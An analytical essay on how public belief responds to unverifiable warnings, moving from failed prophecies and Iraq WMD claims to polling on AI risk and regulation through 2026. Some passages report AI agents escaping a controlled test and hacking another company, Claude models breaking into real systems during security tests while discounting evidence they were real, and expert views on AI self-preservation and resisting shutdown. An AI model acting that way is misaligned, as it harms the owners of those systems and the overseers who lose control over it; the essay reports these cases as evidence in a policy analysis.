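A false alarm may make other people stop listening, but for decades the standard view was that it could strengthen the belief of those who raised it. That view came from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had infiltrated a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. The book reported that when neither came, her followers believed more strongly than before and began to seek publicity and converts. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people who have given up a great deal for a belief will look for ways to keep it.

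In 2025 Thomas Kelly published a critique based on newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive. He found that the group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date, and that Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. The researchers had also interfered. Their observers supplied fake psychic messages, and Riecken, whom members treated as a spiritual authority, later admitted that he had helped bring about the story's climax. Kelly concluded that the book's central claims were false and that its writers knew it. The researchers' interference would make the case poor evidence even if the book's account were accurate.

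Other groups have reacted differently. In 1960 more than 100 members of an American evangelical church spent 42 days in underground shelters, waiting for a nuclear war. The psychologists Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden found that the members kept their faith afterward but did not try to convert anyone. Most of the Millerites, who expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, drifted away when he did not. A minority reinterpreted the date and founded what became the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

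Many Jehovah's Witnesses expected the present world to end in 1975. The number of active Witnesses worldwide fell slightly in the late 1970s and then began to grow again, even though some of the new recruits must have known about the failed date.

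## What changes when the public cannot check the claim?

When people cannot check a claim, their support for a policy based on it depends largely on how much they trust whoever made it. Anyone on the coast can see whether a hurricane arrived, but few people can read a government's intelligence reports or examine an AI model that a company has not released. Trusting such a claim can still be reasonable if people are likely to learn later whether it was true, which is a safer assumption for warnings about hacking than for warnings about extinction.

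Many people will support even a war without proof of the threat, though more will if there is strong evidence. In a September 2002 NBC poll, 82 per cent of Americans said that strong evidence of a nuclear weapons programme would justify using force to remove Saddam Hussein, and 59 per cent said that the administration's belief that one existed would be enough without proof, according to the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann in *The Marketplace That Failed*.

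### Why trust can be reasonable

*The Benefit of the Doubt* (2007), by the political scientist Michael Colaresi, argues that the public may be acting sensibly when a leader's approval rises at the start of an international crisis. Other scholars had attributed this rally effect to patriotism, or to opposition politicians who stop criticising the leader. A leader knows things about a threat that voters do not, and may be unable to reveal them without helping the enemy. Although voters can't judge the evidence, they can judge whether the leader would risk lying. That risk depends on verification after the fact, the public's chance to learn later whether a claim it could not test was true. If journalists or legislators will probably uncover a lie, and voters can then punish the liar, the leader has a reason to be honest and voters have a reason to believe the warning.

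As a simplified example, suppose a leader gains 2 units of political benefit from a false alarm and loses 10 if someone exposes it. If *q* is the chance of exposure, the leader can expect to gain 2 − 10*q* by lying, which is positive only when *q* is below 20 per cent. At 30 per cent the leader loses 1 unit on average, and at 10 per cent the leader gains 1. A voter who thinks the chance of exposure is 30 per cent therefore has some reason to believe the alarm without seeing the evidence.

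The threshold is the gain divided by the loss, so a weaker punishment raises it. If loyal voters forgive the leader and the loss shrinks to 4, the leader gains on average by lying whenever the chance of exposure is below 50 per cent. If half of all exposures come after the leader has left office, a 30 per cent chance of exposure deters lying no better than a 15 per cent chance, so the leader again gains by lying.

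Colaresi tested the theory on the approval ratings of American presidents. If he is right, presidents should get larger rallies when the public has more reason to expect the truth to come out, and he reported results that fit this prediction. The test is indirect, because approval ratings don't show whether people were thinking about later exposure. Periods when Congress and the press investigate presidents more closely may also differ in other ways that affect approval.

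Honest warnings raise a different problem from the lies in the example. Suppose a scientist believes there is a 1 per cent chance of a disaster, and the public treats any warning as a false alarm if the disaster does not occur. A scientist who gives the warning then has a 99 per cent chance of losing 10 units. The expected loss of 9.9 exceeds the gain of 2, so the scientist would do better to keep quiet. Checking a warning afterwards encourages honesty only if people can find out whether it was reasonable when the scientist gave it, as well as whether the harm occurred. Voters would need to see the evidence the scientist had at the time.

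### How a leader's advantage shrinks

Baum and Groeling (2010) use "elasticity of reality" to mean how far leaders' claims can stray from events before journalists and the public stop accepting them. Early in a war the accepted gap can be wide, because reporters have few sources outside the government. As they find other sources and compare earlier official claims with events, the gap narrows and critics' accounts of the war gain ground. Baum and Groeling predicted that leaders' words and new events would both have less effect on opinion as the war went on, although a lasting change in events might eventually restore their influence.

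To test this, they analysed American news coverage of Iraq from 2003 to 2007, their own survey and more than 200 other surveys of opinion on the war. Baum described some of the results in Nieman Reports' *Reporting From Faraway Places*. The most useful evidence comes from 2007. Official optimism had proved wrong for years, but that year President Bush sent extra troops and conditions improved. Monthly American deaths peaked at more than 120 in May, then fell to 63 in September, 37 in October and 25 in December.

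Most Americans were slow to notice that casualties were falling. After six months of decline, Democrats and independents told Baum and Groeling that the chance of victory had fallen over the past year and that the casualty rate had not changed. Republicans were far more optimistic. Democrats' optimism did not clearly rise until February 2008, nearly nine months after American casualties began to fall.

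Distrust of Bush cannot fully explain the delay, since Republicans had heard the same false claims about weapons. Baum also points to where people got their news. In the experiments, Democrats were more sceptical of good news about Iraq from Fox News than of the same stories from CNN or the main networks. Republicans doubted bad news from CNN and the networks but more readily accepted it from Fox. Fox had been less critical of the war early in the troop increase, so Republicans heard about the improvement from a channel they trusted and Democrats from one they did not. Democrats also had reason for pessimism because the Iraqi government had not used the calm to reconcile the country's factions, which led Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker of the House, to call the policy a failure in February 2008. Someone who agreed with her could know that fewer soldiers were dying and still think the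 war was going badly, but this does not explain why people got the casualty trend wrong.

Distrust also spread to the press, whose job was to check official claims. In the first week of the Iraq war, 85 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military's information, and 81 per cent in the accuracy of press coverage. Pew Research Center found that by April 2007, 21 per cent had no confidence at all in military reports and 27 per cent had none in press reports, views almost nobody had expressed at the start. Trust in both had followed how well people thought the war was going. If people judge sources by how events turn out, accurate reporters can lose their trust along with the government that misled them.

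These findings complicate Colaresi's theory. The public learned more over time, as he would expect, but after the administration had lost its credibility, people disbelieved it even when it was right. A government that exaggerated one AI danger might likewise struggle to convince the public that another was real, or that a danger had passed.

### When outsiders could already refute the claim

Specialists may be able to test a claim that the public cannot. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann (2004) argued that, before the Iraq war began, outside experts could have refuted the claim that Iraq was close to a nuclear weapon. He thought that the "marketplace of ideas", in which open debate in a democracy is supposed to weed out false arguments, had failed almost completely.

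The hardest part of building a nuclear bomb is obtaining enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plants that enrich uranium are large and cannot be moved, unlike the small laboratories that can make chemical or biological weapons. By November 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had removed or destroyed Iraq's enrichment equipment and nuclear material, or confirmed that Iraq had destroyed them. They later rated the chance of an undetected duplicate plant as "remote". Inspectors who returned for four months before the 2003 invasion found no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

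The administration's new evidence was also weak. Officials said Iraq was importing aluminium tubes suitable only for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. But Iraq's centrifuge programme had abandoned that alloy before 1991, the tubes' coating suited rockets, and the order of 120,000 was far too large for enrichment. They also said Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, but one of the documents they relied on was signed by a minister who had been out of office for eleven years.

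Most of the public believed that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons, though they could not check the claim. In a Fox News poll of September 2002, 69 per cent said that Iraq already had nuclear weapons, which was more than the administration alleged. The way the question was asked probably raised that figure, because in Pew's poll a month later most people said only that Saddam was close to having them. Still, about four in five people in the Pew poll believed either that he had nuclear weapons or that he was close, and both beliefs were false. In four polls in February 2003, when inspectors were back in Iraq, between 61 and 90 per cent of respondents thought that Iraq was trying to develop nuclear weapons.

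Kaufmann gives five reasons for the failure. The administration changed the question from whether the United States could contain Iraq to whether anything could deter Saddam from attacking Americans. It controlled which intelligence the public saw. Presidents have more authority on foreign policy than their critics do. The press, independent experts and the opposition did not do enough to challenge the claims. Finally, the attacks of 11 September 2001 had left people less sceptical. The evidence is clearest for the fourth reason, the lack of challenge. None of the more than 30 senators and 100 representatives who attended hearings between July and October 2002 questioned the nuclear claim. The media watchdog FAIR counted 393 sources in two weeks of network news about Iraq in early 2003. More than half were American officials, and only 4 per cent were Americans who expressed any scepticism.

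The political scientist Ronald Krebs disagreed with Kaufmann about the cause, and *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005) sets out both explanations. Krebs thought that the 2001 attacks mattered far more than the powers of the presidency, because frightened people focus on what is possible and neglect how probable it is. An Iraqi nuclear attack on America was very unlikely even by the administration's own account, but after 2001 it was easy to imagine. Daniel Nexon, in the Duck of Minerva blog post *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005), found this largely persuasive but warned that it could become circular, since the opposition's failure does not prove that no opposition could have succeeded.

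An earlier poll supports Kaufmann on one point. In November 1990, eleven years before the attacks, 56 per cent of Americans opposed a war to recapture Kuwait from Iraq, but 54 per cent were willing to fight to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Kaufmann reports that the government had also exaggerated how close Iraq was to a bomb then. So a frightening claim that people could not check was persuasive before the shock Krebs describes, although the poll doesn't show how much more persuasive the shock made it.

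If Kaufmann is right, the same failure could occur with AI whenever a government controls most of the evidence. Krebs's account suggests it would be most likely after a frightening attack or accident. In both cases, a published refutation helps little unless journalists report it and a prominent politician repeats it.

Colaresi's argument depends on the public punishing leaders who lie, but after the invasion the punishment was only partial. In July 2003, 50 per cent said they would be less likely to accept such claims from Bush in future, and 45 per cent said they would be as likely as before. If only half the public punishes a liar, the 10-unit loss in the example above becomes 5, and lying is worthwhile up to a 40 per cent chance of exposure. Military success also made the claim matter less for a time. At the start of the war, 38 per cent thought it would be justified even if nobody ever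 found banned weapons. By 1 May, after Baghdad had fallen, 79 per cent thought so. The long decline in support described earlier came later, as the occupation went wrong.

### Who can test claims about AI?

The public can check some AI claims itself but has to rely on specialists for others. The table sorts the main kinds of warning by who could check them.

| Claim | Who can test it | When |
|---|---|---|
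| AI is already causing harm, such as lost jobs or faked images | People affected, journalists and statisticians | As the harm happens |
| A model could help someone do harm, such as break into computers | Evaluators with access to the model | Before or soon after release |
| A future AI system could escape control and cause extinction | Nobody, in time to act on the answer | Only after someone builds the system |

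Visible harms are the easiest to check, but people can still disagree about their cause. Someone who loses a job knows it at once, but the employer may have cut it for reasons other than AI. National statistics can show that employment has fallen in an occupation without showing that AI was responsible. A warning that AI will take jobs could therefore stay in dispute for years after the jobs have gone.

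Evaluators can measure what a model can do by giving it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it. Most people cannot repeat the test, so they have to trust the evaluator. The test also doesn't measure how much harm people will do with the model. A model may write an attack that works in a laboratory, but criminals may never use it or defenders may block it.

Colaresi's theory explains why people might trust a claim that they expect to check later, but the extinction warning is the only one that nobody can confirm in time. If someone builds the AI system and the warning is right, no one is left to punish those who said it was safe, whereas if the warning is wrong, the people who gave it can be blamed. While a ban prevents anyone from building the system, neither side can be shown to be wrong. The theory therefore gives people little reason to trust either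 side about extinction.

Researchers can test some of the smaller claims within a warning about extinction, such as whether current AI systems resist being turned off or behave differently when they seem to be under observation. The United States loosened its rules on recombinant DNA after similar tests of specific fears. Tests on current AI systems would not settle whether a much more capable system would behave the same way, which is largely what specialists disagree about.

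Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, most of them academic researchers in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The respondents fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Thirty-five per cent agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, while 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

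The experts agreed more about whether to worry. Seventy-seven per cent said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent also said that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have held both views. Two newspapers could each accurately report one of these results and leave their readers with opposite impressions of what experts think.

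The survey has two weaknesses as a guide to expert opinion. Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and they may have had stronger views than the rest. Safety researchers made up about 9 per cent of the sample, so their results rest on roughly ten people, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Field also found that the experts least familiar with safety concepts were the least worried, but the comparison cannot show whether they are less worried because they have not read the arguments, or have not read the arguments because they find the subject implausible.

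### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, saying it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. This was a company's own restriction, not a law, but few outsiders could test the claim Anthropic used to justify it, and the restriction kept the model from most of the people who might have tested it.

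People had reasons both to believe Anthropic and to doubt it. In experiments about the Iraq war, statements that hurt the speaker's own party moved opinion more than statements that helped that party. A company that holds back a product loses sales, which makes its warning more credible than one it could give without losing any. However, a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it. In terms of the earlier example, the company could gain a lot from exaggerating, so only a high chance of exposure would deter it.

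Outsiders checked part of the claim within about two months. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

The review confirmed that the model could turn flaws into working attacks. Attackers need that ability, so the result supports Anthropic's decision to keep the model from the general public. The result on finding flaws was unclear. Defenders need to find flaws before attackers do, so this leaves uncertain how much the selected organisations gained from having access. Someone who read only that the review was mixed could miss that it supported the main reason for the restriction.

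The seven-month estimate also suggests that restricting one model would protect people less after about the end of 2026, when other developers' models would reach the same level if the trend continued. On 9 June, before that point, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The company could do this without a vote or a new law.

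This case was well suited to checking a claim after the fact because the claim was about something measurable, the review came while people still remembered the warning, and the reviewers did not work for the company. But the review largely supported Anthropic's claim about exploitation, so it can't show how people would react if outside reviewers found that a company had invented a danger.

### Whom do people trust?

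Most Americans have little confidence in the organisations that have the most information about AI. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, about six in ten adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and about as many had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. In another survey that year, by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security research group, about seven in ten wanted independent experts to carry out safety tests.

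Despite these results, people may still believe a company's warning, because someone can distrust its promise to behave well and still believe it when it admits that a product is dangerous. Distrust of companies is also a reason to restrict AI regardless of any prediction about risk. If an outside review showed that a company had exaggerated a danger to attract customers, some people might conclude that the industry needed stricter rules. The opposite happens when a government is found to have exaggerated a threat, because the government both gives the warning and asks for the power to act on it.

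People who doubt that officials can regulate AI may accept a warning about its risks and still oppose a particular law. If they also suspect that the government is using the warning to gain control over speech or industry, they may doubt the warning itself. A failed prediction from a government agency could therefore reduce support for a restriction more than a failed prediction from a company.

Independent experts are the obvious people to check both, but Field's survey suggests that experts who agree on a test's results may still disagree about what those results mean for future systems. People who want independent experts to test AI may assume that the experts will agree.

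### Two predictions for undecided claims

When nobody can settle a claim about AI risk, public support for restrictions might be unusually durable, because if the danger lies in a system nobody has built, no inspection can rule it out. Support might also be unusually fragile, because people without their own evidence depend entirely on whom they trust.

The first prediction rests on simple probability. Years without a disaster are evidence against a forecast that gives a yearly risk. They are not evidence against a warning that a superhumanly capable AI would kill everyone, because people who give that warning and people who reject it both expect no disaster before such a system exists. Those years therefore give neither believers nor doubters a reason to change their minds.

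The second prediction follows from how people use expert opinion. Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. A voter who gives the worried group a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, and the other group the rest, should expect a risk of 10*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) per cent. The voter can then apply the shepherd's rule to a restriction that would remove the whole danger. The table gives the smallest *w* that would justify supporting it.

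| Risk at which the restriction becomes worthwhile | Trust needed in the worried experts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 8% | 80% |

If a scandal or a party quarrel cut a voter's trust in the worried experts from 60 to 30 per cent, the voter's estimate of the risk would fall from about 6 per cent to about 3. A voter who thought the restriction worthwhile at a risk of 1 or 2 per cent would still support it, but one whose threshold was 5 per cent would now oppose it. Both predictions can therefore be right about different people. Support should last among those who would lose little from a restriction or who think AI could do enormous harm, but it should be fragile among those who would lose a lot from the restriction.

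By the same arithmetic, public support for safety tests that barely burden people could survive a large loss of trust in the worried experts, but support for a long pause that delayed new medicines would depend on that trust. People who respond to what is possible rather than how probable it is, as in Krebs's account of fear, would hardly notice a fall in risk from 6 to 3 per cent. Their support would depend more on how vivid the danger seemed, and it could fade as the event that frightened them grew more distant, even if the experts' views stayed the same.

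Disagreement among experts may also have little effect on public opinion until people connect it with something they already care about. Specialists disagreed about catastrophic AI risk well before 2026, and large American majorities still wanted AI restricted that year. The Iraq evidence suggests that opinion divides further when each party has its own trusted sources. If Republican and Democratic leaders sided with opposing groups of AI experts, voters could change their views on an unresolved claim without any new evidence.

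## Has support for AI restrictions followed the claims about AI risk?

Since 2023, American support for restricting AI has followed the claims about its risks only loosely. The share of people who worried that AI could end the human race fell by about ten percentage points between April 2023 and late 2024, then recovered. About two thirds of Americans supported a pause in 2023, 2025 and 2026. In the first half of 2026, opposition to local data centres rose sharply, although people did not expect more harm from AI than before. By December 2026, events had not clearly refuted any of the main warnings, so polls cannot yet show how support would change if one were refuted.

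### Where the main warnings stood in December 2026

| Warning | What had happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI will take jobs | Fewer young people in the most exposed jobs in some countries; no clear fall in total employment | Mixed evidence |
| Criminals will use AI to hack | Attacks with AI agents rose sharply from September | Partly borne out |
| AI models will act against their operators' wishes | Companies disclosed several cases from July | Borne out on a small scale |
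| AI will help people make biological weapons | No significant benefit to novices who used models from mid-2025 | Undecided |
| AI will cause human extinction | Nothing that could settle the question | Undecided |

The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no fall in total headcount. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI probably contributed there. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 American adults in early April, 74 per cent said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI.

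The milder warnings about hacking have come true. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September by people using AI tools. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

Until 2026, the warning that AI models would act against their operators' wishes rested mostly on argument and laboratory tests. That summer OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems without either company noticing at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they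 were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. These cases confirm that models can take serious actions that nobody wanted. Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence for the fear that AI will develop aims of its own, because the models were still pursuing their assigned tasks.

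Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the warning about biology in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models did not significantly change how many people completed a core set of tasks. A trial of that size can miss a moderate benefit, and companies have since released much more capable models. The result is evidence against the warning for beginners using 2025 models, but it doesn't show how much AI can help beginners now, or people with training.

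In September Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. If that doesn't happen, it would be only weak evidence against his estimate. Suppose someone takes his figure as exactly 10 per cent and thinks he is as likely to be right as a sceptic who says 1 per cent. After ten years without extinction, their belief in Hubinger's figure should fall from 50 per cent to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48 per cent.

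### The accusation of crying wolf

Critics say AI safety campaigners have already raised false alarms. At a *New York Times* conference in late 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said people had expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world. Kevin Roose, the columnist moderating the discussion, thought people were starting to discount warnings about AI because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended.

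Guo's historical argument is shaky. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers in 1889 feared overhead wires after one killed a telegraph worker, but these were fears of local harm. A closer match to fears about AI is a 2008 lawsuit in which a man in Hawaii tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole and swallow the Earth. Almost all physicists who responded said the machine was safe. AI researchers have given no such assurance, and most of those in Field's survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

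To support his complaint, Roose needs an example of a warning about AI that failed. Soon after he made it, a writer who shared the campaigners' concerns asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had proved false. No reply supplied one. The 2023 letter calling for a pause, the one-sentence extinction statement and Yudkowsky's article in *Time* gave no dates. Geoffrey Hinton did give a range in 2023, when he said he expected AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong until 2043. But the search was informal, and fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them on the writer's side.

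The replies included some proposals that look worse in hindsight. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, published a report that classified AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Models trained with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations fell into the category that could pose an existential risk if they pursued the wrong goals. Meta had already released a model above that level for anyone to download, and no disaster followed. The writer called this a mistake but not a failed prediction, because a rule that guards against a danger does not imply that the danger is certain. The distinction is sound, but many people will not make it, and a threshold that ordinary products soon pass is easy to criticise.

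The writer also said it would be fair to accuse the campaigners of crying wolf if AI capable of taking power from humanity does not appear within ten years at most. In the discussion that followed, one reader argued that politicians do not act urgently on hedged warnings. Another put the chance of doom at about 90 per cent and was willing to look foolish if humanity survived.

Critics of AI warnings most readily cite GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. Newspapers reported that the company thought the program too dangerous to release. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and in November 2019 it published the full model and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

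Whether this was a false alarm depends on which claim is meant. Nobody at OpenAI had said that GPT-2 could cause a catastrophe, so the episode is not evidence about warnings of extinction. The feared misuse of GPT-2 itself mostly did not happen, though the staged release might have prevented some of it. The broader fear, that people would use text generators to flood the internet with fakes and spam, came true a few years later with better models. The staged release resembled the recombinant DNA rules because the people who imposed the restrictions could watch for harm and relax them when they found none.

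### Worry about extinction fell and came back

YouGov's polls are the longest series on a single question about catastrophic risk. On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the letter calling for a pause, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. The extinction statement came out in May, but the combined share was slightly lower when a smaller YouGov (2023) poll repeated the question in November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives a figure for late 2024 from a survey with the same wording, and YouGov (2025) continues the series and also asks about AI's effect on society.

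| When | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect a negative effect on society | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | | YouGov |
| November 2023 | 43% | | YouGov |
| Around December 2024 | 36% | 34% | MarketingProfs; YouGov |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% | YouGov |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% | YouGov |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | 46% | YouGov |

Worry fell ten points from April 2023 to the end of 2024, too large a drop to be chance. No warning had been proved wrong by then, because none had set a date that had passed. Worry probably fell because the letter and the statement dropped out of the news while the systems that people used did nothing alarming. Sean_o_h feared a larger version of this for 2028. Within about 16 months of the drop, by April 2026, worry had returned almost to its April 2023 level, before any company had disclosed that its models had broken into real systems.

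Support for restrictions did not visibly fall when worry about extinction dipped. Soon after the 2023 letter, 69 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development, in a poll whose question mentioned the letter and its signers' fears. The Future of Life Institute found 64 per cent support for a pause in 2025, and Data for Progress found 68 per cent in 2026. The questions differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable. The University of Maryland's figures are a better check because the researchers asked about the same proposal twice. Support for government tests of AI that makes important decisions about people was 81 per cent in 2024 and 79 per cent in 2025, around the time worry about extinction was lowest.

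If everyone who stopped worrying about extinction had also turned against a pause, support for it would have fallen to about 59 per cent by the end of 2024. The polls on a pause come from other years, so a fall of that size could have gone unnoticed, but any such fall was temporary.

The revival in worry was uneven. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. This gap is worth watching because opinion about the Iraq war split further as each party's supporters came to interpret the same events differently.

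So far Democrats and Republicans differ much more on how serious the risks of AI are than on whether to regulate it more. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll in which 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks very serious. A few weeks later, 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans told Navigator Research they wanted more regulation. If the two samples are comparable, at least 32 per cent of Republicans want more regulation without thinking the risks very serious. More regulation also has the support of 57 per cent of people who say they love AI, although some of them may also think it dangerous.

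### Jobs in the country and jobs at home

More people now believe the warning that AI will reduce jobs, though the evidence is mixed. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71 per cent of all respondents expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61 to 73 per cent. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found that the share expecting job losses rose from 73 per cent in 2025 to 79 per cent in 2026.

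Workers' concern about their own work has hardly changed. In YouGov polls, the share who worried that they would lose their job, hours or pay because of AI was 35 per cent in both July 2023 and June 2025, and 36 per cent in April 2026. Their expectations for their own industry changed more. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in it was 48 per cent in August 2024, 31 per cent in June 2025 and 41 per cent in April 2026.

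Belief that AI will take jobs nationally has grown, while the personal experience that could test this claim has stayed rare. People who expect others to lose their jobs to AI may be slow to notice if that does not happen, because they would learn about it from statistics and the news. A sudden loss of belief is therefore less likely than if most people judged the claim by their own workplace.

General unease about AI began to rise before either of these. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase came in the first two years. Adults under 30 kept growing more worried, and 2026 was the first year in which a majority of them (55 per cent) were more concerned than excited.

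RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 39 per cent of people told Fox News in 2023 that they were confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and 36 per cent said so in January 2026, a change small enough to be chance. Most people who want more regulation therefore want it from a government they expect to do it badly, which could limit how much credit any new rule gets.

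### What changed in 2026, and when

The Annenberg panel is the best measure of change in the first half of 2026, because researchers questioned nearly all the same people twice, first between 17 February and 20 March and again between 16 June and 19 July. The last column gives the range that probably contains the true change. If the range includes zero, the change could be due to chance.

| Answer | Feb–Mar | Jun–Jul | Change in points | 95% range |
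|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 | −2.1 to +7.2 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 | −7.2 to +2.4 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 | +6.9 to +16.6 |
| Support new data centres in their area | 21.3% | 14.4% | −6.9 | −10.8 to −3.1 |

Demand for regulation rose slightly while expected harm fell slightly. If demand depended closely on expected harm, the two would have moved in the same direction, but both changes are within the margin of error, so this is only weak evidence against a close link. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also measured how each person's answers changed, which removes the noise from having slightly different people in each wave. On that measure, demand for regulation rose 3.4 points, with a range from −0.3 to +7.1, so a small real increase is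 likely but not certain.

Opposition to data centres rose in every group, including from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans, from 57 to 69 per cent among Democrats, and from 41 to 57 per cent among people aged 65 and over. The share strongly opposed rose from 31 to 44 per cent. Since the same people did not expect more harm from AI, something else must have driven most of the increase. Electricity is a strong candidate. In a poll that RealClearPolling reported in February, 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 per cent the risk of blackouts and 21 per cent job losses. Support for restricting data centres can therefore rise, and presumably fall, with power bills.

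These changes came before the main disclosures of the summer, since Annenberg's second wave ended eleven days before Anthropic published its first cases. Much of the demand for restrictions was also in place earlier, so the incidents could not have caused it. In March, Quinnipiac University reported that Americans' views of AI were souring. At the start of April, 48 per cent told YouGov that AI should be much more regulated and another 27 per cent somewhat more, while 4 per cent wanted less regulation. In May, 71 per cent of people in an Economist poll by YouGov (2026) said that AI was developing too fast.

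Two poll series span the summer. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent saw AI's effect on society as negative, according to The Straits Times. That was up from 36 per cent in August, and no earlier poll in the series, which started in March, had found more than 39 per cent. A three-point change could be due to chance in polls of this size. Navigator Research found that 66 per cent wanted more regulation in October, up six points from December 2025. There is no summer reading to show how much of that increase came after the incidents.

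The importance people gave the issue changed far more. Navigator Research asks people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent the following August, then to 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October. Early that summer, in The Argument's discussion of its own polling, Kobe Yank-Jacobs had worried that only a crisis would make the public treat AI as a pressing issue.

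In the same two months as the incidents, a researcher at Anthropic resigned in September over the risk of extinction, AI companies called for a slowdown, and candidates were campaigning for the midterm elections. The Straits Times reports that 69 per cent of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed news of the companies' call. The polls can't separate the effects of these events. They do suggest that the events of the summer raised the priority people gave to AI more than they changed minds about whether to regulate it. Most people already wanted regulation, so there were fewer left to persuade. If that is right, several quiet years might first lower the priority people give to AI rules, and legislators might lose interest while two thirds of the public still favoured regulation when asked.

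### Experiments that raise the claimed risk

Over the same years, people heard about job losses, hacking, extinction and data centres all at once, whereas experiments can change one message at a time. The largest study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), covers three experiments with about 10,800 people. Randomly chosen groups saw news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, a source of present harms such as bias, or a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more to begin with.

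Some critics of the extinction warnings had argued that these warnings draw attention away from harms that are already happening. The experiments count against that, at least for the effect of a few headlines. If the two worries simply add up, as these results suggest, people who stopped fearing extinction would stay about as concerned about present harms as before, rather than become more concerned. But the experiments only tested adding a fear, not removing one, and if the extinction warning were publicly discredited, people might also lose trust in those who warn about other harms.

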